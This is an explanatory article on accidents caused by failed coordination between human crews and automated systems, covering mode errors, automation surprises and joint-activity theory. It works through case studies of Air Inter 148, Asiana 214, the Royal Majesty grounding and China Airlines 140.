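# Accidents from failed coordination between people and automated systems

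## What coordination between people and machines requires

An automated system is a machine that carries out part of a task, such as holding an aircraft at a set height, without a person continuously working the controls. Aircraft, ships, air-defence batteries and cars have such systems, and software agents now do comparable work inside computer networks. Few of these systems work alone. For example, pilots set and monitor the autopilot, air traffic controllers plan around what the aircraft is about to do, and other traffic has to keep clear. Coordination means fitting these activities together.

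After an accident involving people and automated systems, investigators look for a part that broke or a person who did something plainly wrong. Sometimes they find neither, because the equipment worked as designed and a trained crew did what made sense given what they believed was happening. In these cases, the failure may lie in the coordination between the crew and the equipment.

### Breakdowns between crew and automation

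Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, drew on several years of simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline cockpits. They argue that crew and automation work as a single team, and that in these accidents the coordination within the team broke down. They reject the two usual explanations, "human error" by the pilot and "over-automation" (the decision to hand so much of the flying to machines), because both assume that person and machine are separate components and that one of them must be defective.

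Their clearest case for this is the mode error. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to the same input or situation. For example, the letter keys type capitals when Caps Lock is on. Someone who types a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on has made a mode error, an action that would have been right in another mode. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the setting and a device that gives one keystroke two meanings, so blaming either alone leaves out part of the explanation. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of such breakdowns, the designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed". That may well have been true, but such a system can still leave its users with a false idea of what it is doing.

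An automation surprise is an event in which the machine does something its users did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. Woods and Sarter credit the idea to a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. Before the surprise, the crew misjudge what the automation will do, perhaps because a pilot made an entry in the wrong mode or the system changed mode by itself in response to flight conditions, and they carry on unaware. In the studies, crews generally discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the cockpit displays, when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

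The potential for such surprises is greatest, according to Woods and Sarter, when three conditions come together:

- the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner;
- the user's mental model, meaning the working idea of how the machine behaves in different situations, has gaps;
- the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, relative to what is happening around it.

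The combination is worse than any one of these conditions alone. Pilots are likely to watch for the result when they have just pressed a button, so they tend not to be watching when the automation makes a change nobody ordered. A pilot with a complete model of the automation could still foresee the change, and one with good feedback could still notice it. Gaps in pilots' models are hard to close because training is limited. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in airline service. The claim about the three conditions is a pattern that Woods and Sarter drew from many studies, but they attach no probability to it.

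Most surprises end harmlessly. Those that don't are often what Woods and Sarter call "going sour" accidents, a term from earlier research on incidents in operating theatres. Such an accident starts with a minor event from which the crew could recover. Small misjudgements, omissions and miscommunications between people and automation then accumulate until the team's management of the situation has, in effect, made it dangerous. Woods and Sarter suggest the phrase "managed flight into terrain" for some crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground, because the automation was handling the aircraft while the crew supervised it.

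The escalation principle describes part of the mechanism. As trouble grows, people need more information and have to communicate more, so any extra work caused by an awkward machine comes when they have the least capacity to spare. Usually the crew's skill stops the situation from getting worse. It keeps getting worse when several other things are also wrong, such as fatigue, an unfamiliar situation or a late transfer of control.

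An explanation with so many contributors risks fitting any accident. "Coordination failed" could become as lazy a verdict as "pilot error", and Woods and Sarter warn that nothing improves if investigators merely replace "pilot error" with "designer error". The diagnosis becomes useful when investigators can identify which information should have passed, between whom, and by what time. To do that, they need an account of what successful coordination consists of.

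### Joint activity and the convoy

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods, 2004) defines joint activity as work in which what each party does depends on what the others do, and all intend to work together. By this definition, two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together. The paper builds on the linguistic work of Herbert Clark, who had shown how much coordination an ordinary conversation takes, and extends it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching.

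Joint activity depends on a usually tacit agreement that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Everyone who enters it accepts some extra work. They give up some short-term goals for the sake of the joint one, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others if they intend to drop out. The parties must also be predictable to one another and able to redirect one another as conditions change.

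The parties also need common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and keep updating as they work. They bring some of it with them, gain some from what they have been through together, and get some from what they can observe around them. Common ground makes short messages possible. For example, a relay runner can call "stick" without explaining about the baton. Common ground also continually erodes as people see different things and interpret them differently, which is why Klein and colleagues describe it as a process of checking and repair.

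Their example, simplified from a 1991 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going near his house. It seems Bob only needs to follow her.

Before they leave, Alice has to know that Bob will be following her until he reaches streets he recognises. Otherwise she will drive as she usually does, and he will lose her at the first traffic light that changes. Bob also has to know that she has agreed. Asking a friend to tell Alice is not enough, because if Bob never hears whether she said yes, he can't tell how to interpret what she does next. Suppose she turns down a series of side streets. Bob will assume this is the route if he is sure she agreed, but otherwise he may decide that she is lost and give up, and Alice will circle back to look for him.

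Alice has to drive differently because of the agreement. She slows down, pays more attention to her mirror, stays behind traffic she would normally overtake, and gives up a shorter but more complicated route. Bob, in turn, has to let her know that he is still following if he takes a wrong turn, because she may otherwise conclude that he now knows the way and no longer needs her. Whoever decides to leave the convoy must tell the other first. Failing to do so is especially damaging, because the other driver goes on making allowances for an arrangement that no longer exists.

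The human example applies only in part to an autopilot, which does not agree to anything, and Klein and colleagues caution against relying on any single analogy for coordination. But most of what Alice and Bob owe each other is specific information at a specific time, and engineers can build a machine that supplies it without deciding whether the machine intends anything. Researchers have since built design methods on this idea.

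### The terms applied to machines

If a self-driving car took Alice's place, Bob would be its *peer*, meaning any person or machine whose work depends on what the automated system does, whether or not they operate it. Bob would have no controls for the car and might never have read its manual, but his journey would depend on it. The co-pilot, the controller and the driver in the next lane can all be peers.

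*Observability* is how well others can see what the machine is doing, what state it is in and what it will do next. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name it as one of two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. Displaying the data is not enough. Airliners of the 1990s showed the current autopilot modes as small labels on the pilot's main display, but a pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes could slip in unless you stared at the display.

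*Predictability* is how well others can foresee the machine's actions, so that they can plan their own. *Directability*, the other property on Christoffersen and Woods' list, is how easily others can change what the machine is doing when they need to. An off switch provides a little directability. But Woods and Sarter consider a choice between fully automatic and fully manual a poor arrangement, because the person ends up taking over the whole problem while the situation is getting worse. That is one kind of *handover*, the passing of control between person and machine, in either direction.

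*Pushing* information is telling a teammate something before being asked, and *pulling* is asking for it. Alice pushes if she phones Bob to say she is about to stop for petrol. Bob pulls if he phones to ask why she has stopped. *Anticipation* is acting on a forecast of what a teammate will need, such as information, time or room, before they ask. Alice anticipates when she slows down early for a light that Bob would otherwise miss.

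Pulling information, or asking for it when needed, often isn't enough, even when everyone answers honestly. Klein and colleagues describe a pattern they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, in which one party wrongly believes that another knows something. The other party doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so it doesn't ask, and the first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

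One example is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and, with the captain's agreement, arranged a new route, which air traffic control approved. When the aircraft passed to the next control centre, the controller there rejected the change and put it back on the original route. The captain accepted this, assuming that the controller knew about the weather, but the controller did not have all the information. The dispatcher, who was looking after about 30 other flights, thought the matter was settled and never learned that the controller had rejected the new route. The storms trapped the aircraft to their south, where it circled until fuel ran low and the crew decided to fly through the weather to land.

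People can misunderstand even a direct question. In a flight simulation, researchers presented an airline crew with a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would have unbalanced the aircraft, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no, and the crew spent another ten minutes establishing that the leak was real. The aircraft had been handling badly, but the first officer assumed that the others already knew about the leak. He thought the captain was asking whether he could keep the aircraft level, which he could.

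Pushing more information also has risks, because it can interrupt people. Klein and colleagues cite accidents to which interruptions contributed, such as when a controller's request reached pilots halfway through a checklist and they missed a critical step. Several experiments have tested whether teammates who push information do better overall.

### What accident evidence can and cannot show

The Miami flight and the fuel leak involved only people, and neither ended in a crash. The stronger evidence about machines comes from accidents. Official investigations are detailed, and with good recordings investigators can establish what a crew selected, what the aircraft did and how many seconds passed in between. One such case proves that a sequence of events is possible. Calling the sequence a coordination breakdown is a further claim, which investigators sometimes make themselves and later authors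 often add.

Accident reports can't show how common the problem is, because they cover only cases that ended badly. If every aircraft of some type has an autopilot that changes mode by itself, then every crash of that type will involve such an autopilot, including crashes to which it contributed nothing. Estimating how dangerous the feature is would also require data on flights where the same confusion arose and the crew resolved it, and most of those leave no public record. Woods and Sarter found the same kinds of breakdown in simulators and routine operations, mostly without serious consequences. They suspected that going-sour accidents made up a significant part of the remaining risk in aviation, and said that only future data would show whether that part was growing.

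Hindsight distorts the record further. A reader who knows that the aircraft hit a mountain can pick out the one reading that mattered from a hundred others. Woods and Sarter use this as a rough test. An incident is probably of the going-sour type if reviewers later say that all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects whether people attribute an event to error. *Perspectives on Human Error* adds that the search for causes tends to stop once it reaches an individual who acted erratically in a system that otherwise "worked as designed". The often-repeated statistic that failures of human performance contribute to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps may therefore partly reflect where analysts stopped looking. Hindsight can also mislead anyone searching old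 reports for coordination breakdowns, because it makes a missing message look as obvious as a missed warning.

Airliners became far safer over the decades in which they became more automated. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that scheduled commercial flights in aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms had 85 accidents in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, a rate of 0.11 per million, down from 0.27 the year before. Figures for single years vary widely, and deaths rose to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The longer trend is steadier. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between the last two decades.

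It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives its fourth generation of jets a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the rate for the previous generation. Software in the newer jets keeps the aircraft within safe limits of flight, and Airbus says in *Accident Rates* that this protection helped cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 per cent. These are a manufacturer's figures, and newer aircraft may also differ in age, in who flies them and in where they fly. Much of the historical fall in accident rates also came earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, gives more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, nearly two decades before the first of Airbus' fourth-generation jets entered service.

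Even so, cockpit automation has quite possibly prevented many more crashes than it has helped to cause. In an accident rate, the crashes that automation prevented offset those that began with a crew misunderstanding it.

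## Machines that change what they are doing without the crew noticing

The typist in the Caps Lock example of a mode error had pressed the key, but on an aircraft or a ship the machine may have changed the setting by itself.

Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change. The system switches because of its internal logic, the conditions its sensors detect, or the way it processes an input that the pilot made for another purpose. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, give an example from an ordinary climb:

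1. A controller clears the flight to a higher altitude. The pilot dials the new figure into the autopilot's altitude window and the aircraft climbs.
2. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches to "altitude capture", the mode in which it eases into level flight. This is the indirect mode change. A label flashes on the pilot's display.
3. The controller assigns a new altitude, below the aircraft's present height.
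4. The pilot dials it in, exactly as before. This is now a mode error, because in capture mode the autopilot does not respond to the new figure.
5. The aircraft doesn't level off at either altitude and keeps climbing, which surprises the pilot.

Practice does not help much here because the height at which the autopilot switches depends on the aircraft's energy at the time. That height varies between flights, and the crew can't set it. A pilot might make the same entry at the same point on many flights and find that it nearly always works.

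The three accidents below differ in what put the machine into the wrong mode. Near Strasbourg, the crew probably gave a command meant for another mode. At San Francisco, a pilot's inputs changed the mode as a side effect. On the *Royal Majesty*, a cable came loose. (At Nagoya in 1994, covered in the next section, the crew struggled against a go-around mode.)

### Air Inter 148: an angle entered as a rate

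On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon, at night and on instruments. The crew had planned to approach from the opposite direction and circle round to land, but that would have meant waiting for three other aircraft to depart. Their own altitude and speed ruled out a direct approach to runway 05, so they chose the complete approach procedure for that runway. The controller shortened it by guiding them by radar to the start of the final approach. They began their descent from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon. The aircraft hit a wooded mountain at about 2,620 feet, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

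To set a descent on the A320's autopilot, the pilot chose an angle in flight-path-angle mode or a rate in feet per minute in vertical-speed mode. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the cockpit conversation indicated that the crew intended the normal 3.3-degree descent. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute, which the panel would have shown as "-33" in vertical-speed mode.

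The two commands are far apart. The descent rate for a given angle is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so:

descent rate (feet per minute) = ground speed (knots) × 101.3 × 0.0577 ≈ 5.84 × ground speed

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives 800 feet per minute as the correct descent rate at normal approach speed. For the 3.3-degree descent the crew wanted, that rate corresponds to a ground speed of about 137 knots. The same angle would require about 1,050 feet per minute at 180 knots, and would require 3,300 only at about 565 knots. At 137 knots, descending at 3,300 feet per minute gives an angle of 13.4 degrees, about four times as steep as the crew wanted.

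The error also left the crew only about 43 seconds from the start of the descent until the aircraft hit the mountain, having lost 2,380 feet at an average of 3,300 feet per minute. It should still have been at 4,300 feet at that point, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

The investigators were confident about the flight path, which they reconstructed from the recorders, and that the autopilot stayed engaged until the crash. They thought the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode, and found that nobody had changed the mode during the final turn or at the start of the descent, except to leave the mode that held the altitude. But they could not establish directly why the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute.

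The commission therefore worked by elimination. It divided the possible causes of the excessive descent rate into two complementary groups, then kept dividing each group until it reached causes it could test against the recordings, the wreckage and known defects. The first group covered cases where the aircraft had responded normally to the crew. The crew might have forgotten to change mode, tried to change it and failed, or known the mode but misinterpreted the rate they had requested. The second group covered equipment faults.

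The commission did not fully rule out a failure of the autopilot's control panel, according to its conclusions as quoted by Aviation Safety Network. It found that the design of the vertical-mode controls "could have contributed" whether or not the panel failed. Confusion between the two modes is therefore the leading explanation, but it is not proven. The French civil aviation authority had already warned airlines about the risk of confusing the modes by 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, according to the commission's recommendations, published in English by the FAA.

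Neither pilot explicitly mentioned anything abnormal on the voice recording. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320. An Air Inter pilot who had travelled in their cockpit earlier that day said the two men spoke only when the work required it, and called the atmosphere "strained". If one of them had read the mode and the number aloud, the other might have caught the mistake.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

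An autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a speed the crew have chosen. On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco believed the autothrottle was holding their speed when it was not. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its official investigation as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

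The trouble began with a descent that was too shallow. According to the accident summary *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, the crew had accepted an instruction to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and when they got there they were well above the normal three-degree path. What followed, in the NTSB's account, was a series of attempts to get down:

1. The pilot flying selected "flight level change speed", a mode for moving to a chosen altitude, in order to descend faster. The selected altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so the automation began to climb. The autothrottle changed from its speed mode to its thrust mode.
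2. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle changed to "hold", a mode in which it does not control airspeed.
3. He lowered the nose and the aircraft descended more quickly, with the engines at idle and nothing automatic left to add power when it slowed down.

The cockpit displays labelled the autothrottle's modes SPD (speed), THR (thrust) and HOLD. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the third pilot, who was observing, noticed the change to HOLD, and none of them had spoken about the modes. According to the investigators' slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the pilot flying selected flight level change without calling it out, just before his colleague, who was busy with the flaps, moved them to their next setting.

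At 500 feet, the lights beside the runway would have shown the aircraft slightly above the correct path. The Flight Safety Foundation describes these indications as deceptive because the aircraft was losing speed rapidly and was about to sink below the path. The crew could also have seen that the thrust was at idle and the rate of descent was high. By the time they decided to climb away, the aircraft was no longer able to.

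The hold mode exists for the pilot's convenience. Roger Cox, who chaired the NTSB's operational factors group in this investigation, explains that on older aircraft a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. With hold mode, the autothrottle gives way when it senses the pilot moving the levers. This helps a pilot who is deliberately managing the thrust, but the Asiana pilot moved the levers to cancel an unwanted climb. The autothrottle still gave way, and he didn't know that he now had to control the thrust himself.

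Other 777 pilots already knew about this and called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change, according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). UPI (2013) reported that the pilot flying had only 43 hours on the type.

AIN's *Asiana 214* reports the NTSB's finding of probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control, monitored airspeed inadequately and began a go-around too late. In the board's view, two contributing factors made a mode error more likely. The autothrottle and autopilot systems were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately.

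### The Royal Majesty: a receiver that stopped using satellites

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* has the best documented mode change of the three, which the equipment made without a command from the officers. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

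On the Royal Majesty, a Raytheon satellite receiver supplied the ship's position to an STN Atlas autopilot, which steered along a programmed track. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the receiver's antenna cable had pulled out of its connector. The signal first dropped out 52 minutes after departure, returned briefly, then failed for good at about 13:11. The receiver was set up to switch to dead reckoning when it lost the signal, which meant estimating the position from the last known one using the ship's compass heading and speed. This kind of dead reckoning can't account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways.

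When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it set the status marker on each position it sent to the autopilot to "invalid". However, it still identified itself with the code for a satellite receiver, because the industry's data standard had no code for a receiver working by dead reckoning. Raytheon's engineers assumed that any device receiving the positions would check the marker. STN Atlas's engineers assumed that a satellite receiver that lost its satellite signal would send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position, so they did not program the autopilot to check the marker. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

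This resembles the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown that Klein and colleagues describe, except that here two companies' engineers made false assumptions about each other's work, years before the voyage. Each company's design would have worked if the other company had made the choice it expected, but the NTSB put more of the responsibility on STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard and could have programmed the autopilot to read the marker.

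The people on the bridge had very little to go on:

- The receiver gave a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in total.
- Its screen, 3 inches by 3.5, showed the letters "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to indicate that it had no valid satellite position. It was in the chart room, behind the main console.
- It could also trigger a separate, louder alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
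- The main console, where the officer on watch usually sat, looked exactly as before.

Another safeguard failed. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres, which allowed it to detect a bad satellite position. But when the receiver had no satellite position, it used dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were bound to agree and the alarm couldn't detect the problem.

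The officers trusted that alarm because it had usually sounded on earlier voyages when poor reception made the map on the radar display jump about, a problem they called "chopping". They treated the alarm as their main warning and paid little attention to the letters on the receiver. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. The company had moved the antenna four months before the accident to reduce the chopping. After the move, the antenna cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it or kick it. The NTSB could not determine whether a crew member had damaged the connection in that way or during maintenance, or whether it failed for some other reason.

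The ship drifted 17 miles sideways in about 33 and a half hours, counting from the first loss of signal. (The NTSB's "more than 34 hours" is counted from departure.) The drift averaged half a nautical mile per hour, too slow for anyone to feel on a ship making between 14 and 19 knots.

Officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They copied the coordinates from the receiver, so the chart agreed with the radar map, and both were wrong. The ship also had a working Loran-C system, which used radio stations on land to find the ship's position and would have shown the error. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C position with the receiver's at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

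The chief officer expected to meet the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and by coincidence a target appeared on his radar at about the right time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. He couldn't identify it by eye because of the glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that they had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

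### Simulator studies and pilots' own reports

Woods and Sarter based their account on investigations published between 1992 and 1997, including full-mission simulations in which they observed crews working with the automation. Some of the problems they saw came from familiar weaknesses in interface design that lead to predictable errors. Pilots in the same research described incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

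An advantage of a simulator is that researchers know exactly what mode the system is in and can compare that with what the pilot thinks. But they design the flights to bring out mismatches between the two, so the error rate in a simulator doesn't measure how often pilots make these errors in airline service.

For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched a US database for safety reports that airline crews had filed about automation in 2012. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described an automation surprise. In 149 of these (64 per cent), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic controllers were the first to spot 63 per cent of the deviations from course. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often give new instructions.

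Trippe and Mauro classified each report by what had surprised the crew, which was an unexpected mode change in only ten of them. If the mode changed and nobody noticed until the aircraft missed its altitude, the report would probably count as an altitude deviation. The figure of ten is therefore a poor measure of how many surprises began with a mode change.

Pilots' actions led to the surprise in 140 of the 213 cases where the researchers could identify a trigger. In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control when they set off the unexpected response, much as in the altitude-capture example. These figures depend on crews choosing to report events and describing them accurately, and they don't measure how often such surprises happen per flight.

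Mauro and colleagues tested whether pilots understand the modes well enough to predict them. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain surprises in which the automation had worked properly, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot received three of the five scenarios. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all correct.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots with only correct explanations |
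|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | The turn onto the beam was too sharp for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
| Ignored a new altitude and kept climbing | It had already switched to altitude capture | 49% |
| Did not turn immediately after take-off | It was below the height at which the autopilot allows turns | 48% |
| Kept its old heading after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
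| Missed the height limits on a programmed descent | The flight computer's calculations depend on position, speed and height, and are hidden from the pilot | 21% |

Pilots did best on the radio beam, where someone flying by hand would face the same difficulty, and worst where the answer depended on calculations inside the flight computer. Experience made no measurable difference, even though the captains in the sample averaged almost 11,000 flying hours. Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation.

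About half of these pilots could not fully explain altitude capture on the questionnaire, even though they were at a desk with time to think and knew that something odd had happened. Predicting such a surprise in flight ought to be harder. However, a questionnaire can't show what the pilots would do in a cockpit, and some of the scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew.

### "The mode was on the display"

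An obvious objection is that the crews should have read their displays, since monitoring the machine is their job. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver showed the letters DR and SOL for most of the voyage, the Asiana cockpit displayed HOLD, and the panel at Strasbourg would have shown which mode was selected.

Investigators partly agree. The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes of the grounding, and also named the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The ship's depth alarm was set to zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding. At San Francisco, the airspeed was also displayed, so the crew could have noticed that the aircraft was getting too slow without understanding hold mode.

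The officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked the receiver every hour and wrote down the coordinates, which appeared on the same small screen as the letters DR and SOL. They testified that they had seen the letters before and knew what they meant. But they were looking for the coordinates, and after more than three years of reliable service they had no reason to suspect that anything else on the screen had changed. If they had been told to check more often, they would have plotted more wrong positions on the chart.

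At San Francisco, the pilots needed to understand the HOLD label as well as read it. In that mode the autothrottle would not prevent the aircraft from slowing down, and the NTSB found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained this adequately. At Strasbourg, if the leading explanation is right, the crew could have looked at the figure 33 and seen the number they expected.

People are also generally poor at watching for a rare change in a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB cites experiments and earlier airline accidents as evidence. STN Atlas, which made the ship's autopilot, warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in the task.

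"They should have read it" is a fair criticism of some of these people, particularly the second officer, who ignored his lookouts and misled his captain. But it is much less useful for preventing the next accident, because it relies on people to do something the evidence shows they do badly. For ships' bridges, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, data standards that identify dead reckoning explicitly, and navigation systems that compare independent sources of position and alert the crew when they disagree. Most of its recommendations did not depend on anyone happening to glance at a label. The *Royal Majesty* already carried two independent sources of position, and the NTSB concluded that the ship might not have run aground if the autopilot had compared them.

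## People and machines giving opposite commands

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* left the autopilot alone because they thought the ship was on course. In the three accidents below, the pilots could feel that something was wrong and tried to correct it, while automatic equipment moved the tail to pitch the aircraft the opposite way. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew were trying to land with an autopilot set to climb. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down because a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high.

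### How the two come to work against each other

An airliner's tail has a small wing, the horizontal stabiliser, with a hinged flap called the elevator along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator with the control column, pushing to lower the nose and pulling to raise it. When the speed or engine power changes, the pilot may have to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose steady. Trimming removes that effort by using a motor to tilt the whole stabiliser until the nose stays steady by itself.

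The elevator makes quick corrections and the stabiliser makes slow ones, but the stabiliser is much more powerful. On the Airbus A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone. A pilot can hold the nose down against a badly set stabiliser for a while, but if the setting is bad enough, even full elevator can't overcome it.

Autopilots can also adjust an aircraft's trim in opposition to the pilot. If an autopilot is set to climb and the pilot pushes on the column to descend, the autopilot detects that the aircraft is below its programmed path and trims the nose up. The column then becomes heavier, so the pilot pushes harder, and the autopilot trims further. Each keeps counteracting the other, and this can happen even when no equipment has failed.

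*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) distinguishes conflicts over what the person and the machine observe, how they interpret it and what they do about it. In the 737 MAX crashes, the conflict began with observation, because the software was using a false reading. At Nagoya, the instruments were right, but the crew and the autopilot were flying different manoeuvres.

### China Airlines 140

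On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600R was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The lever sits below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots move it in the same direction as they move the thrust lever to reduce thrust. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) of Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission notes that a pilot could trigger it during normal use of the thrust levers.

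A pilot caused this mode change directly, by hand, and the captain noticed within seconds. He pointed out the slip to the first officer and said "disengage it". But 13 seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not determine which pilot, and the voice recording contains no clear announcement. The pilots may have hoped that the autopilots would return the aircraft to the normal descent path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots began a go-around.

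Pressing the button for land mode did not cancel go-around mode. The pilots first had to select another mode for both the vertical and the horizontal path, but the commission concluded that they had probably pressed only the land button. The captain kept telling the first officer to push the nose down, and he did.

The table follows the two surfaces through the next minute. A negative stabiliser angle raises the nose, and the elevator angles shown lower it.

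| Local time | Event | Height | Stabiliser | Elevator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go-around lever | 1,070 ft | −5.3° | 0° to 1° |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | 1,040 ft | −5.3° | 3.5° |
| about 20:14:36 | Stabiliser reaches its nose-up position | 880 ft | −12.3° | 8.5° |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 700 ft | −12.3° | still nose-down |
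| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust | 570 ft | −12.3° | 9.9° |
| 20:15:11 | Captain calls for a go-around | 600 ft | −12.3° | near its limit |

Initially, the first officer's pushing cancelled the effect of the trimming. Once he reduced thrust, the aircraft began to descend, as the crew wanted. The flight path therefore looked roughly right while the stabiliser and elevator were moving towards opposite limits.

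The crew had little else to warn them. The trim indicators and the turning trim wheels were on the centre pedestal, out of view of a pilot looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark. During development, the A300-600 had an alarm, the "whooler", that sounded when the stabiliser moved, in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to make it sound less often just before touchdown in automatic landings. Airbus instead disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command.

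The first officer pressed his trim switch three times, but the switch does nothing while the autopilot is on. The two pilots also failed to keep each other informed. The first officer didn't tell the captain how heavy the column had become, and the captain had no way to feel it.

Disconnecting the autopilots did not move the stabiliser. Two seconds later the first officer reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down, yeah." The aircraft was slowing down and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was increasing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. An automatic protection responded by increasing thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and cut the thrust, then gave up on the landing and applied full thrust. The aircraft pitched up to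 more than 52 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

In most modes, pushing the column with more than 15 kilograms of force would have disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, it overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the design assumed that crews would not keep pushing or pulling for long with the automatic system engaged. The operating manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, but told pilots not to use it when the autopilot was working normally. The Japanese commission thought pilots might read this as both recommending and prohibiting the override.

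The FAA describes three incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which pilots of Airbus aircraft tried to push the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. In the third, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It climbed and stalled four times before the crew recovered.

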